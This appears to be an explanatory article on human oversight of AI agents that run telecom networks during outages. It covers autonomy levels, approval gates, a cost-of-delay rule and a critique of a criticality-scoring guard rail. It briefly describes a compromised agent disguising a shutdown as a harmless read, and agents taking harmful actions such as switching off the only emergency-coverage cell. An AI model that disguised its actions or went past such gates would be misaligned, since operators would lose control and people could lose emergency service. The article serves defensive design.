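# Human oversight of autonomous network agents during emergency outages

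## Autonomous networks and the work left to people

A network agent is software that monitors a telecom network, decides how to respond, and acts through the operator's management tools. Many newer agents run on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Operators want agents because their networks have grown beyond what their staff can manage. Telecoms Tech News (2026) describes networks with equipment from several vendors, millions of cells and service configurations, and more alarms in a day than control room staff can read.

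Human oversight of autonomous network agents means the arrangements that let people set an agent's goals, approve or stop its actions, and take over when it fails. It matters most in an emergency outage, a loss of service wide or serious enough to endanger people, especially by blocking emergency calls. Most of what operators have automated so far is more routine, and what they have left to people is easiest to see in that routine work.

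### The network and its control room

Phones connect to a mobile network through its masts and radios, which make up the radio access network (RAN). Fibre and microwave links join the RAN to the core, which authenticates users and routes calls and data. TM Forum, an industry association of operators and their suppliers, treats the RAN, the links and the core as separate domains, along with fixed access and data centres. Operators have mostly automated one domain at a time, but a fault in one domain often sets off alarms in another.

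An operator monitors and repairs its network from a network operations centre (NOC). According to TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024), NOC work covers every task that does not need a site visit: analysis, prediction, devising and deciding on a solution, dispatching engineers and operating equipment remotely. In an outage, the staff read the alarms, work out which services have failed and for whom, locate the fault and agree on a repair. They then make the repair remotely or send someone to the site, check that service has returned, and close the ticket.

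### One fault, from alarm to repair

Suppose the software in one mast's radio unit hangs and phones nearby lose their signal. 3GPP, the body that writes the technical standards for mobile networks, sets out the steps for handling such a fault in *Generic autonomous network level*. First, a person or a system collects the alarms, performance figures and configuration data, and filters the alarms, since a single fault can raise dozens. The next steps are to recognise that there is a fault and establish which part of the network it is in, since a silent mast may be healthy but have a broken link behind it. The root cause, here the hung software, must then be found. The last steps are to compare possible repairs, choose one, such as a restart, and carry it out. If phones don't reconnect, the cycle starts again with the new measurements.

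When software goes round this cycle of measuring, analysing, deciding and acting without a person at each step, engineers call it a closed loop. Closed loops are older than agents. In the conventional kind an engineer writes the rule beforehand: on this alarm, under these conditions, restart the unit. That works for as long as faults match the rules. When one doesn't, as NGMN Alliance's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026) points out, staff have to reassess the situation, change the workflow or write another script. (The NGMN Alliance is an association of mobile operators.)

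An agent starts with a goal, such as restoring service at a site, and works out the steps itself, using existing scripts and controllers. The NGMN document describes how such a system handles a customer's fault ticket. A supervising agent assigns the investigation to an agent for the RAN, which returns a probable cause with limited confidence. The supervising agent then consults an agent for the core network. If the core agent returns a different cause and a repair that conflicts with the RAN agent's, the supervising agent compares the two and chooses one. If the repair requires physical work, an engineer goes to the site.

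The same flexibility makes oversight harder. An engineer who writes a restart rule has in effect reviewed every restart it will trigger, but an agent may send the live network an action that nobody has considered. Gabriele Di Piazza, a vice-president at the automation vendor Blue Planet, said in Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026) that operators could validate the older models over time, but generative systems can hallucinate or compound their errors, so operators have to build trust again from the beginning. The usual remedy is an approval gate, which checks a proposed action before it reaches the live network and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person.

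### Six levels and five functions

The industry measures network autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5, like the one for self-driving cars, first published in TM Forum's white paper *Autonomous Networks* (Boasman-Patel, Sun and colleagues, 2019). A network's level depends on who performs each of five functions. Awareness is finding out what is happening in the network, analysis is working out why, decision is choosing what to do, and execution is doing it. 3GPP's *Concepts and background* defines the fifth function, intent, as translating what an operator or customer wants into detailed instructions and reporting whether the network has delivered it.

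3GPP included the scale in its standards. The table below follows 3GPP's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* and adds TM Forum's row on applicability as the last column.

| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | People | People | People | People | n/a |
| 1 | Both | Both | People | People | People | Select scenarios |
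| 2 | System | Both | Both | People | People | Select scenarios |
| 3 | System | System | Both | Both | People | Select scenarios |
| 4 | System | System | System | System | Both | Select scenarios |
| 5 | System | System | System | System | System | All scenarios |

Human oversight changes most between Level 3 and Level 4. People still share in the analysis and the decision at Level 3, but only in setting the goal at Level 4. TM Forum describes this as a change from systems that assist humans to humans who assist machines. Boasman-Patel and colleagues attached repair times to the levels, from weeks at Level 0 through days, hours and minutes to seconds at Level 4, while at Level 5 services "never fail". These were ambitions rather than measurements, but they would leave little time at the upper levels to consult a person about each repair.

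In a note to its table, 3GPP specifies that a decision reviewed by a person prevails over a conflicting one generated by the system at every level, including Level 5. The levels therefore describe who normally does the work and do not limit people's authority to overrule the system. That authority is of little use, however, to someone who does not learn of the conflict in time.

### Why Level 4 stops at "select scenarios"

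Assessors score individual scenarios, which TM Forum defines as an operation flow combined with a network domain, such as fault management on the RAN. The blueprint lists eleven flows, including service delivery, network change, fault management and complaint handling. Pairing them with the domains gives several dozen combinations. TM Forum's road map concentrates on 20 scenarios from 2025 to 2027 and leaves the more complex, end-to-end ones to 2028–2030.

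Level 4 is attainable because it is restricted to one flow and one domain, where engineers can describe most of the faults beforehand, supply the right data and test the repairs. Level 5 has no such restriction, and the NGMN Alliance's description of it includes the ability to generalise to unforeseen situations. A Level 4 system may do every job it was designed for as well as a Level 5 system, but it leaves other jobs to people, and a large outage is quite likely to be one of those.

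NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, received the country's first Level 4 validation in June 2026. The validation concerns atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and slows the fixed wireless service available to some 800,000 homes and businesses. Mitchell (2026), in *NBN Co wins TM Forum Level 4 for service assurance*, notes that such interference can appear quickly and over a wide area, which makes it well suited to software. Ericsson (2026), which supplied the system, says an AI agent turns a service goal into tasks, monitors performance, predicts degradation, isolates the cause, and then generates, evaluates and executes a response. If the response does not help, the system can return the network to its earlier configuration, a step called a rollback. TM Forum confirmed all eight capability areas at the highest option, for a score of 4.0.

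The validation covers only one flow, service assurance for a single fixed wireless service. Ericsson says the system works without human intervention "in the standard operational flow", but the announcement does not define that flow. It presumably excludes a mast without power, a failure in the core, and a rollback that itself fails. Telecoms Tech News suggests asking any operator that makes such a claim what counts as non-standard, how often it happens, and who is on the rota when it does.

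In TM Forum's blueprint, the Level 4 target for fault management automates every phase except "necessary site visits", a heading that covers hardware work and, oddly, "high-risk command review". People therefore still review some high-risk commands at this level. Some remote repairs also keep a manual review, and the software alerts staff when they need to take over.

Malaysia's Digital Nasional Berhad (DNB) offers a rare figure for the share of incidents that falls outside automation. Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* (2026) reports a partial Level 4 validation for RAN fault management, covering three of five fault categories: equipment, communications and environmental faults. DNB says that these make up 98% of its day-to-day incidents. An outage that cut off half the country would count the same in this figure as a faulty fan at one mast,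 so it doesn't measure how much of the harm from outages falls in the other 2%.

### How far operators have got

The number of validated scenarios is rising fast. Telecoms Tech News reported that TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators by June 2026. By November its chief executive, Nik Willetts, put the number at 53 across 20 providers, up from 15 across six a year earlier, with 87% of them from Asia, according to TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026).

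Surveys that rate each operator as a whole show much slower progress. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026) describes a March 2026 report for which TM Forum surveyed 125 people at 80 companies. Of those surveyed, 21% put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% the year before. In August the NGMN Alliance placed most operators at Level 2 or 3. These findings are consistent with the validation counts, because an operator can have two scenarios at Level 4 and run everything else at Level 2. Willetts also said in November that almost 40% of providers now have ambitious targets for autonomy, up from 25%, but that figure measures plans rather than current levels of autonomy.

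The surveys contradict one another. Fierce Network also cites a study by the consultancy Accenture that found 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1, which is incompatible with most of them being at Level 2 or 3. This is partly because TM Forum's evaluation tool is excessively subjective, as TM Forum itself found. Operators may also exaggerate out of vanity. Kailem Anderson of Blue Planet told Fierce Network that one very large North American carrier privately admits to being between Levels 1 and 2, while operators publicly claim to be between Levels 3 and 4. Blue Planet sells automation software and gains if operators feel behind, so his account should be treated with some caution. His colleague Di Piazza goes further and denies that automating a single function counts as Level 4. He is wrong by TM Forum's definition, but his objection reflects how easily people mistake a claim about one scenario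 for a claim about a whole network.

Better evidence has begun to appear. In November 2026, CAICT, a Chinese research institute, tested fault management in China Unicom's core network against live-network data, and TM Forum then validated the result. The company's announcement, *China Unicom Completes the World's First Standardized Live-Network Assessment of Autonomous Networks* (PR Newswire, 2026), gives a score of 3.8 and a diagnostic success rate of 98.3%, so roughly one diagnosis in sixty failed. The rate does not measure how often repairs worked.

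### Approving, watching and taking over

The research firm TeckNexus tracks 50 operators and has found none that has removed the human reviewer from exceptions, Telecoms Tech News reports. The reviewer's role varies. A human in the loop must approve an action before it proceeds, while a human on the loop watches it proceed and can stop or reverse it. The NGMN Alliance uses "on the loop" more loosely, for people who play a role only in exceptional circumstances, which would include an engineer who isn't monitoring the network until called.

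The engineer who receives an escalation probably has the hardest job. An agent tends to escalate, or hand a decision to a person, after it has failed to resolve the fault and perhaps changed the network in trying. The engineer must then quickly understand the whole situation, whereas someone approving a single restart needs to understand only that restart. The NGMN Alliance finds that existing frameworks give too little guidance on how engineers should receive escalations or override an agent, and that many of the necessary dashboards do not yet exist. There may also be fewer engineers to use them. Roy Chua, an analyst at AvidThink, told Fierce Network that he expects 20 engineers to be able to run a nationwide network in about three years.

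Not every action in an emergency needs a person's approval. When Winter Storm Fern cut power to more than a million customers in the United States in January 2026, T-Mobile's automated network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep people connected, according to its technology chief. No control room could have approved those one at a time, and approval would probably have added little. Switching off a mast, restarting part of the core or choosing which users lose service so that others can call for help are different kinds of action, but an agent might take any of them with the same tools and in the same minute. The Level 4 label does not distinguish them from antenna adjustments. Which decisions should stay with people when the network handles most situations alone?

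## Faults that cannot wait for a person

The case for leaving people out is strongest when a repair must happen before a person could approve it. Some repairs have deadlines of milliseconds, which no approval procedure could meet. Others could wait a few minutes for an engineer, though people who have lost signal would go without it for longer. Most of the tasks operators now want agents to do are in this slower group.

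### From milliseconds to hours

The fastest repairs happen in the fibre links. An operator often runs two routes between important sites, and when a digger cuts one, the equipment at each end moves the traffic to the other. Engineers call this protection switching and usually design it to finish within about 50 milliseconds of detecting the break. A person needs roughly four times as long just to press a button when a light comes on. Nobody needs to make a decision at that moment either, because the link's designers chose the response years earlier.

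Radio control is nearly as fast. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group that writes specifications for radio networks built with parts from several suppliers, sorts control loops by speed. Loops shorter than 10 milliseconds run inside the base station and control, for instance, which phone transmits next. Loops of 10 milliseconds to 1 second run in a separate controller, which can move phones from a crowded cell to a less busy one nearby. Slower loops run in the management system.

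A person takes minutes to diagnose a fault when the alarms point clearly at one unit, and hours otherwise. T-Mobile's *Every Second Counts* (2026) describes a fairly favourable case in which the company's network teams took about an hour to improve coverage remotely after a tornado, roughly 72,000 times as long as a protection switch takes.

Agents built on large language models fall between these extremes. They need seconds or minutes to query systems, reason and act, so they are too slow for protection switching and the radio loops, where conventional automation already works. The argument that people are physically too slow is therefore conclusive for that automation, which nobody proposes to supervise step by step, but weaker for agents. Rob Soni, AT&T's vice-president for RAN technology, says in TelecomTV's *Rob Soni on AT&T’s Open RAN progress* that he expects AI-driven actions to speed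 up from days and hours to minutes and then seconds. While an action still takes minutes, an operator could ask an engineer about it, and what matters is how much harm the wait would do.

A failed mast shows why waiting for a person can be so harmful. Nearby masts can tilt their antennas to cover the gap, but this spreads the same capacity over more people. Each tilt also changes the signal in neighbouring cells, so the tilts have to be coordinated. Raj Savoor, who runs network analytics at AT&T, says in Fierce Network's *AT&T’s network foundation models take telco ML to the next level* that "you just couldn't do that at a human scale". According to PhoneArena's *AT&T just gave its network the ability to fix itself* (2025), AT&T's software works out within seconds how nearby masts should change, while people monitor the results.

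T-Mobile's technology chief, John Saw, makes the same case in Fierce Network's *T-Mobile CTO*. He says that getting human engineers in the loop is "going to take a while", and that in trials the company's newest software made adjustments almost 60% faster than before. But without knowing how many seconds or minutes the adjustments took before, we can't tell from that percentage how much a human check would slow them down.

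### Reviewing 700,000 changes a day

Even if each decision could wait, there may be too many for people to review. Yigal Elbaz, AT&T's network technology chief, told a conference in May 2026 that AI already makes "about 700,000 changes on a daily basis" in the company's network, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Network X Americas*. Soni, who chairs the Telecom Infra Project, an industry group, gave the same number at the same event, but for actions related to the RAN, according to the group's *At Network X Americas, TIP Explores AI for Telecom Networks in Practice*. Both men speak for AT&T, so Soni's statement doesn't independently confirm Elbaz's, and neither account breaks the number down by kind of change.

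Taken at face value, 700,000 changes a day is about 8 every second. At one minute per change, engineers would need about 11,700 hours, or 1,460 eight-hour shifts, to review a single day's changes. A minute is also a short time to judge whether a new antenna setting will harm a neighboring cell.

There are too many changes for people to review them all, but they could review some. Reviewing 1% of the changes would take about 15 shifts a day, which a company of AT&T's size could staff. Reviewing one in a thousand would occupy fewer than two people. The difficulty is then choosing which changes to review, and operators increasingly use risk scores for that.

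Using the same software for many of these changes also carries a risk, because its mistakes may repeat. If a fault in its data or its model affected every change, the software would make about 7,300 bad changes in the 15 minutes before an engineer noticed. People can cap the number of changes per hour, limit how far any setting may move and check samples afterwards, all of which take little time during an outage. They can't prevent repeated mistakes by approving changes one at a time.

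### Winter Storm Fern

T-Mobile has published the most detailed claims about automation in a real emergency, Winter Storm Fern in January 2026. During the storm, the company relied on its self-organising network, software that measures coverage and retunes masts automatically. Such software is older than language-model agents, although T-Mobile now describes its version as AI-powered.

Saw told Reuters, in an interview carried in CNA's *AT&T, T-Mobile tighten AI guardrails as autonomous networks remain years away*, that the software restored coverage to about 66% of affected customers within an hour and 90% within eight hours. Most of them regained service before power. T-Mobile's press releases give 68% and 98%. The one-hour figures are close, but by Saw's numbers 10% of affected customers still had no coverage after eight hours, compared with 2% in the releases. EconoTimes' *AT&T, T-Mobile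 Expand AI Network Tasks* (2026) notes that the figures conflict and that neither account explains why.

AI's share of the recovery is even harder to establish. T-Mobile's September release, *T‑Mobile Adds New AI-Powered Intelligence and Resilience to Make Its 5G Network* (2026), credits the result to the software "together with generator deployments". A generator brings a mast back whether or not the software has moved the antennas on neighbouring masts. The release also says that the software saved battery power and so kept masts running for more than 250,000 additional minutes, but it doesn't say how many masts that total covers or how the company worked out when each would otherwise have shut down. To isolate the software's contribution, T-Mobile would have to compare similar masts with the software switched on and off, or compare the recovery from Fern with the recovery from an earlier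 storm that did similar damage to the power supply.

Coverage is also a weaker test than service, because a phone may show a signal from a distant mast but fail to connect a call when thousands of other phones are competing for the same capacity. The releases don't report how many calls succeeded, or how many of the 30,000 antenna adjustments made matters worse. T-Mobile also has a commercial interest. Saw told Fierce Network that he wanted customers and investors to know how well prepared the company was.

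The story of Fern is still decent evidence for letting software move antennas on its own during a storm. A correct move helps quickly, and a wrong one affects a few cells until the next cycle corrects it. The story provides no evidence about repairs to the core.

### Operations centres without staff

Deutsche Telekom has given a language-model system similar freedom. Its RAN Guardian, built with Google's Gemini 2.5, consists of several agents that work in sequence. The first searches online directories and social media for public events in Germany and estimates their size and location. Another checks whether nearby antennas can carry the expected crowd, watches the load in real time and recommends measures. A third carries these out, for example by reallocating capacity or changing a configuration, and records the outcome. Deutsche Telekom says work that used to take about an hour now takes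 a few minutes.

How much this speed matters depends on how much warning the operator has. When a festival is announced weeks ahead, there is plenty of time to ask an engineer, so the agent mostly saves labour, but a crowd that gathers unexpectedly, perhaps because of an accident, leaves much less time. Deutsche Telekom seems to accept a distinction of this kind. Tomás (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*, reports that the company will keep human approval for critical changes as it extends agents to the rest of the network.

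Others want to go further and run an operations centre without staff, which the industry calls a "dark NOC". Verizon's chief executive, Dan Schulman, says that his company already resolves 85% of network issues autonomously and aims for 100%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon CEO Eyes Billions in AI Infrastructure Opportunity* (2026). He would remove any network element that Verizon cannot patch remotely. Comcast's network chief claims that the company's local computing centres can resolve 77% of network events by themselves.

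Letting agents make these repairs without waiting for approval can cut costs, which clearly matters to Verizon as it cuts $5 billion from its operating expenses. There is also a good argument that it would make repairs faster and more reliable. Faults happen at all hours, and a tired engineer who has just taken over a shift may well do worse than software that has restarted the same kind of unit hundreds of times. And if staff spend most of the night confirming repairs that were already right, those confirmations lengthen outages for no benefit.

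The argument works for the faults the software already handles but has little bearing on the remaining 15%. Verizon's percentage, like the Malaysian figure of 98%, is based on the number of faults rather than the harm they do. To reach 100%, Verizon would need a network that can respond "to situations for which it was never programmed", as its technology chief, Yago Tenorio, puts it in Constellation Research's *Verizon aims for autonomous network*. AT&T's Jeremy Legg told Reuters that handing whole networks to AI is still "years away", because complex problems need people. An operator might reasonably empty its control room before then and keep engineers on call, but it would wait longer whenever it needed one.

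### What a delay costs and what it buys

Suppose an agent has found a likely repair during an outage and can either make it at once or ask an engineer first. Let pA be the chance that the action is wrong if the agent proceeds alone, and pH the chance that it is wrong after a person has reviewed it. L is the extra harm a wrong action does, h is the harm the outage does each minute, and t is the delay in minutes.

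Acting at once has an expected cost of pA × L. Asking has an expected cost of pH × L, for the mistakes that the reviewer misses, plus h × t for the wait. Asking is the better choice when

(pA − pH) × L > h × t

The left side is the harm that review prevents on average, and the right side is the harm people suffer while they wait for it. Setting h to 1 makes one minute of the present outage the unit of harm. Suppose the agent is wrong 5% of the time alone and 2% of the time with a reviewer, and the review takes 15 minutes. If a wrong action would cause 600 units of harm, as much as ten more hours of the same outage, review prevents 18 units on average and the wait causes 15, so the agent should ask. If a wrong action would cause only 60 units, review prevents 1.8 and the wait still causes 15, so the agent should go ahead without asking. The two sides are equal when a wrong action would cause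 500 units of harm.

| Harm of a wrong action (L) | Delay in minutes (t) | Harm that review prevents | Harm of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15 | 1.8 | 15 | Act |
| 600 | 15 | 18 | 15 | Ask |
| 600 | 45 | 18 | 45 | Act |
| 60 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 | Ask |

The last two rows show how much depends on the delay, which an operator largely chooses. If the engineer is asleep at home and needs 45 minutes to get up, log in and read the alarms, the rule favours acting alone even on the riskier repair. If an engineer is at the desk and can answer in a minute, it favours asking even about the safer one. An operator that leaves its control room unstaffed therefore makes autonomy look more justified under the rule, even though the agent is no more reliable.

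The size of an outage doesn't determine whether the agent should wait for a person, because a large outage tends to raise both h and L. When a core failure has already cut off the whole country, a wrong restart can hardly disconnect anyone else, but it could turn a two-hour outage into a two-day one, for example by damaging the subscriber database or locking engineers out of the equipment.

The rule assumes that a correct repair works immediately and that the reviewer never rejects a good one. It treats the harm per minute as constant, although an outage that is tolerable in its first hour can be much worse by the fourth as backup batteries run down. It also leaves out a useful option, which is for the agent to take a small, reversible step while the engineer reads the evidence for a larger one.

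Estimating its inputs is a bigger problem. An operator can estimate h from the number of customers without service and the emergency calls they would normally make, and it can measure t in drills. Estimating an error rate such as pA requires many comparable cases, and major outages are rare. If an agent had handled 20 of them without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. With pA at 14% instead of 5%, the break-even point falls from 500 to 125, and the agent should ask about many more actions. Data from routine faults would give a much more precise estimate, but success in adjusting antennas is poor evidence of how an agent will diagnose a failing core with half its measurements missing.

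L is probably even harder to estimate. A restart may be harmless on most nights but disastrous when the standby unit has also failed. Its average harm depends heavily on these worst cases, and an operator may never have seen one. The person's error rate is also uncertain. A hurried reviewer who approves whatever the agent proposes would bring pH close to pA, so waiting for the review would have almost no benefit.

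For these reasons, the rule is more useful for planning than for making decisions during an outage. Engineers can debate rough values for each class of action beforehand, check which answers still hold under pessimistic estimates, and set the approval gate accordingly. An agent that estimated its own error rate during the outage would tend to act alone when it had confidently misread the fault.

### Nuclear plants and power grids

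Nuclear engineers have long divided work between people and machines according to how quickly a fault needs a response. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects safety systems to start automatically and work without human help for fast faults, typically those that need a response within 30 minutes. This gives operators time to work out what has happened before anyone's safety depends on their answer. A designer who wants to rely on operators after that period must show that they will have enough time.

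The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows why such a rule makes sense. Emergency cooling pumps correctly started automatically. The operators, misled by an instrument that seemed to show too much water in the system, cut the flow, and part of the core melted. In the rule's terms, pH was higher than pA that morning, so human intervention would have been the worse choice even without any delay.

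A reactor, however, is known by its designers to be safer when it is shut down with cooling running. Automatic systems can bring it to that state with little information about the fault. A phone network has no equivalent, since shutting it down causes the harm that everyone is trying to avoid.

Power grids are closer to the telecom case because the automatic action itself hurts people. When a large power station fails, demand exceeds supply and the grid's frequency drops within seconds. If it drops far enough, other generators disconnect to protect themselves and the whole grid may collapse. Relays at substations therefore cut off blocks of customers when the frequency falls to preset thresholds, without anyone approving it at the time. On 9 August 2019, Britain's frequency fell from its normal 50 hertz to 48.8, and the relays disconnected about 1.1 million customers. Control-room staff decided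 when it was safe to reconnect them, and supplies were back within an hour.

People had made the important decisions when they chose the thresholds and the blocks, long before that afternoon. They could decide in advance because a single number, easy to measure and hard to misread, shows when the grid needs to shed load, and because each relay can disconnect only its own block. Tilting antennas around a mast that has lost power comes fairly close to meeting both conditions, but restarting part of the core based on an agent's diagnosis meets neither.

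## Scoring an action before it runs

Operators can decide in advance which of an agent's actions need a check before they run, much as engineers did for the relays on Britain's power grid. Operators rarely have good figures for the expected harm of acting or waiting, so they can instead score each action using facts that software can look up immediately, such as how much of the network the action affects and how easily someone could undo it.

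Sharma (2026), who works for Ericsson, proposes such a score in *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks*, with enough detail to work through by hand. The proposal addresses a gap in the standards. When an AI model produces an instruction, such as reducing a cell's transmit power by 3 decibels, the management software carries it out without a standard safety check. Under the standards, the operator can switch off the whole model, which also stops its good decisions, but can't reject a single bad instruction. Guard Rail Validation adds an approval gate between the model and the live network that can intercept outputs without any change to the agent.

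### Six dimensions and four levels

The gate rates each proposed action on six dimensions. One depends on slices, which are virtual networks that an operator runs on shared equipment, each for one kind of service.

| Dimension | Points | Weight | Most it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One element 1, several 2, a slice 3, whole network 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Action type | Read 0, configure 1, activate 2, deactivate 3, shut down 4 | 1 | 4 |
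| Service | Sensors and meters 1, mobile broadband 2, ultra-reliable services 3, emergency 4 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Autonomy of the agent | Advisory 0, supervised 1, autonomous 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Reversibility | Immediate 0, delayed 1, irreversible 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Recent pattern | Normal 0, frequent 1, oscillating or burst 2 | 1.5 | 3 |

The score is the weighted sum, with a maximum of 21:

S = scope + type + 1.5 × service + autonomy + reversibility + 1.5 × pattern

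The total determines which check the action must pass.

| Score | Level | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Low | None; the action runs and the gate logs it |
| 5–8 | Medium | The action must stay within limits that engineers have set |
| 9–12 | High | One independent validator must agree |
| 13 and over | Critical | Two of three validators must agree, or all three if the action affects an emergency slice |

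Because of the 1.5 weights, a score can fall between two bands. The gate then uses the lower level, so 12.5 counts as High.

The gate looks up the action type in the network's own data model and ignores the agent's description, so a compromised agent can't pass off a shutdown as a harmless reading. Genuine readings are always rated Low. The pattern dimension is meant to catch trouble that no single action would reveal. An action gets one point if the agent has changed the same setting too often, two if it reverses the agent's own recent change, and two if many different agents are acting on the same equipment at once.

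With these weights, no change by an autonomous agent is rated Low. Even the mildest, a change to one element that serves only sensors, scores 1 + 1 + 1.5 + 2 = 5.5, so the gate will at least compare it with the engineers' limits. That comparison needs no outside help, so it suits the radio controllers that must act within a second. Sharma has those controllers run only this check, using a local copy of the policy, and send any change that fails it to the full gate, though he accepts that this is less safe.

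### The only cell with emergency coverage

Sharma's main example is an energy-saving agent that finds a cell with no traffic and decides to switch it off. The agent is right about the traffic, but this is the only cell in the area that provides emergency coverage. The action affects one element (1), deactivates it (3), touches an emergency slice (4 × 1.5 = 6), comes from an autonomous agent (2), takes some time to reverse (1) and follows no unusual pattern (0):

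1 + 3 + 6 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 13

The total only just reaches the Critical threshold, though Sharma writes that it exceeds the threshold. The gate then consults three validators. A rule-based validator approves the shutdown because the cell has no load. A machine-learning model rejects it because no other cell provides emergency coverage, and a constraint checker rejects it because the area would fall below its guaranteed minimum. An emergency slice requires unanimous approval, so the gate blocks the action and notifies the operator.

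A score one point lower could have changed the outcome. The score would be 12 if either the operator's records classed the switch-off as immediately reversible or the agent were "supervised" rather than autonomous. At 12 the action is High and needs only one validator's approval, so the cell would go off if the gate happened to pick the rule-based validator. Neither change would help someone who needs an ambulance while the cell is off. A lower score for a supervised agent makes some sense, since somebody is supposed to be watching it, but the gate can let the action through without consulting that person.

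The service dimension can change the total further. In a network without slices, the gate treats every cell as ordinary mobile broadband and the total drops to 1 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 10, although people in the area still depend on the cell for emergency calls. If the operator runs an emergency slice on every mast, every cell gets the maximum service score. In both networks, all cells get the same service score, so it doesn't help the gate identify the most important ones.

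The score also doesn't reflect whether other cells cover the area. The action in the example is dangerous because none do, yet switching off a cell with ten overlapping neighbours would also score 13. The validators supplied the missing information, but a simple rule could also check for it. Sharma suggests a rule against switching off the last cell that serves an emergency slice, and his limits for Medium actions include a minimum number of cells per area. Applying such rules to every action, whatever its score, would be safer.

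### Restarting the core during an outage

The energy-saving agent wants to switch something off in a working network. In an emergency outage, an agent is more likely to want to switch something back on. Suppose the core has failed across the country and an agent proposes to restart it. The scope is the whole network (4). Sharma's list of action types doesn't include a restart, but activation (2) is probably the closest. Emergency service adds 6, autonomy 2 and delayed reversibility 1:

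4 + 2 + 6 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 15

If the operator classed a restart as a shutdown, the total would be 17. A core restart is Critical either way, which is reasonable. Unfortunately, so is almost every other action that could restore a national service. Network-wide scope, emergency service and an autonomous agent add up to 12 points before the gate scores the action itself, and any change adds at least one more.

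| Action by an autonomous agent | Calculation | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one network-wide setting, reversible at once | 4 + 1 + 6 + 2 + 0 + 0 | 13 | Critical |
| Restart the core | 4 + 2 + 6 + 2 + 1 + 0 | 15 | Critical |
| Shut down the core irreversibly | 4 + 4 + 6 + 2 + 2 + 0 | 18 | Critical |
| Restart one mast that serves an emergency slice | 1 + 2 + 6 + 2 + 1 + 0 | 12 | High |
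| Restart the same mast too often | 1 + 2 + 6 + 2 + 1 + 1.5 | 13.5 | Critical |

Points above 13 have no effect on the check, so changing a setting that an engineer could restore in seconds needs the same three approvals as an irreversible shutdown. The score works better on an ordinary day, when most proposed changes are small and the few large ones stand out, than in a national outage, when nearly all useful changes are large.

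The pattern dimension can make undoing a mistake require more validators than making it. Suppose an agent lowers the power of a cell that serves an emergency slice. This scores 1 + 1 + 6 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 10, so one validator is enough. Calls start to fail and the agent tries to restore the old value, but the gate treats the reversal as oscillation and adds 3 points, so the rollback scores 13 and needs all three validators. Sharma lets operators exempt planned, coordinated operations from the penalty for bursts, but he doesn't mention an exemption for rollbacks. An operator could easily add one and probably should.

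More fundamentally, the score does not account for the harm of waiting. Restarting a core scores 15 whether it is serving a whole country or has already failed, although the restart would cut off millions of people in the first case and might reconnect them in the second. Urgency matters only later in the procedure, when two pending actions conflict, and even then the gate gives fault recovery priority only if both actions affect equally critical services.

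The gate does much less harm by wrongly stopping the energy-saving agent in Sharma's example, which wastes some electricity, than by wrongly stopping a repair during an outage, which leaves people without service. Requiring unanimity makes wrongful blocks more likely. If each of three validators independently approved a correct restart 90% of the time, requiring two approvals would let through about 97% of correct restarts, while requiring all three would let through only about 73%.

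Unanimity also protects better against bad restarts. If each of the three validators wrongly approved 10% of bad restarts, and their mistakes were independent, about 28 in 1,000 bad restarts would pass when two approvals were enough, and one in 1,000 when all three were required. In practice the protection would be weaker, because the validators' mistakes wouldn't be independent. Sharma requires validators to differ in at least one of model design, training data and checking method, but three validators could meet this requirement and still rely on the same faulty measurements.

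Operators can change the weights and thresholds or write a separate policy for one type of action, such as core restarts. Sharma recommends that they first run the gate in a mode that only records its decisions, so that they can calibrate it before it blocks anything. This should work quite well for energy saving, where an operator can collect thousands of decisions in a few weeks, but hardly at all for national core failures.

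### When the validators don't answer

Sharma's validators are other software: a second model, a set of rules or a lookup of the network's state. People set the policy beforehand, and the gate notifies them when it blocks an action. If a validator can't reach a decision, the gate may escalate to a person, but the operator can have it delay the action or reduce its scope instead. No level requires a person to approve an action before it runs, even though Sharma presents the framework as a way to meet the human oversight requirements in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

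An outage may also cut the gate off from its validators, and Sharma's rules for that case conflict. His description of the validators requires the gate to escalate any High or Critical action if no validator is available, but his description of the High level lets the gate fall back to the limits check when it lacks a sufficiently different validator. He also says, in discussing limitations, that the framework drops to lower levels when validators are absent. For Critical actions, the gate accepts a single validator if too few respond in time, and blocks and escalates the action if none do.

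Under the looser rules, the 15-point core restart could go ahead with one validator's approval. A High action could run with no effective check, because the gate would fall back to the engineers' limits, and it counts the check as passed where nobody has set a limit. Under the stricter rule, both would wait for a person. An operator would have to choose between these rules before using the gate.

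Sharma acknowledges that the framework has had no empirical evaluation. He assesses it by matching its features to known attacks on AI systems and to legal requirements. Nobody has measured how long the checks take on a live network, how many good actions they block or how many bad ones they miss. For now, Guard Rail Validation is best treated as a careful list of what an approval gate has to decide.

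### Limiting what the agent can do

An operator can also restrict an agent's tools, so that some actions never reach the gate. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for network and IT operations, separates tools that read data from those that propose changes and those that carry them out. It describes four grades of agent. A copilot may only search, summarise and suggest queries. An analyst may also run diagnostic tools, and it passes uncertain cases to a person. A planner-executor may draft changes and carry out those of an approved, safe type, provided it has a plan to introduce each change in stages and reverse it if necessary. A closed-loop controller may act continuously, but only within a narrow range of actions and with constant monitoring, automatic rollback and regular audits.

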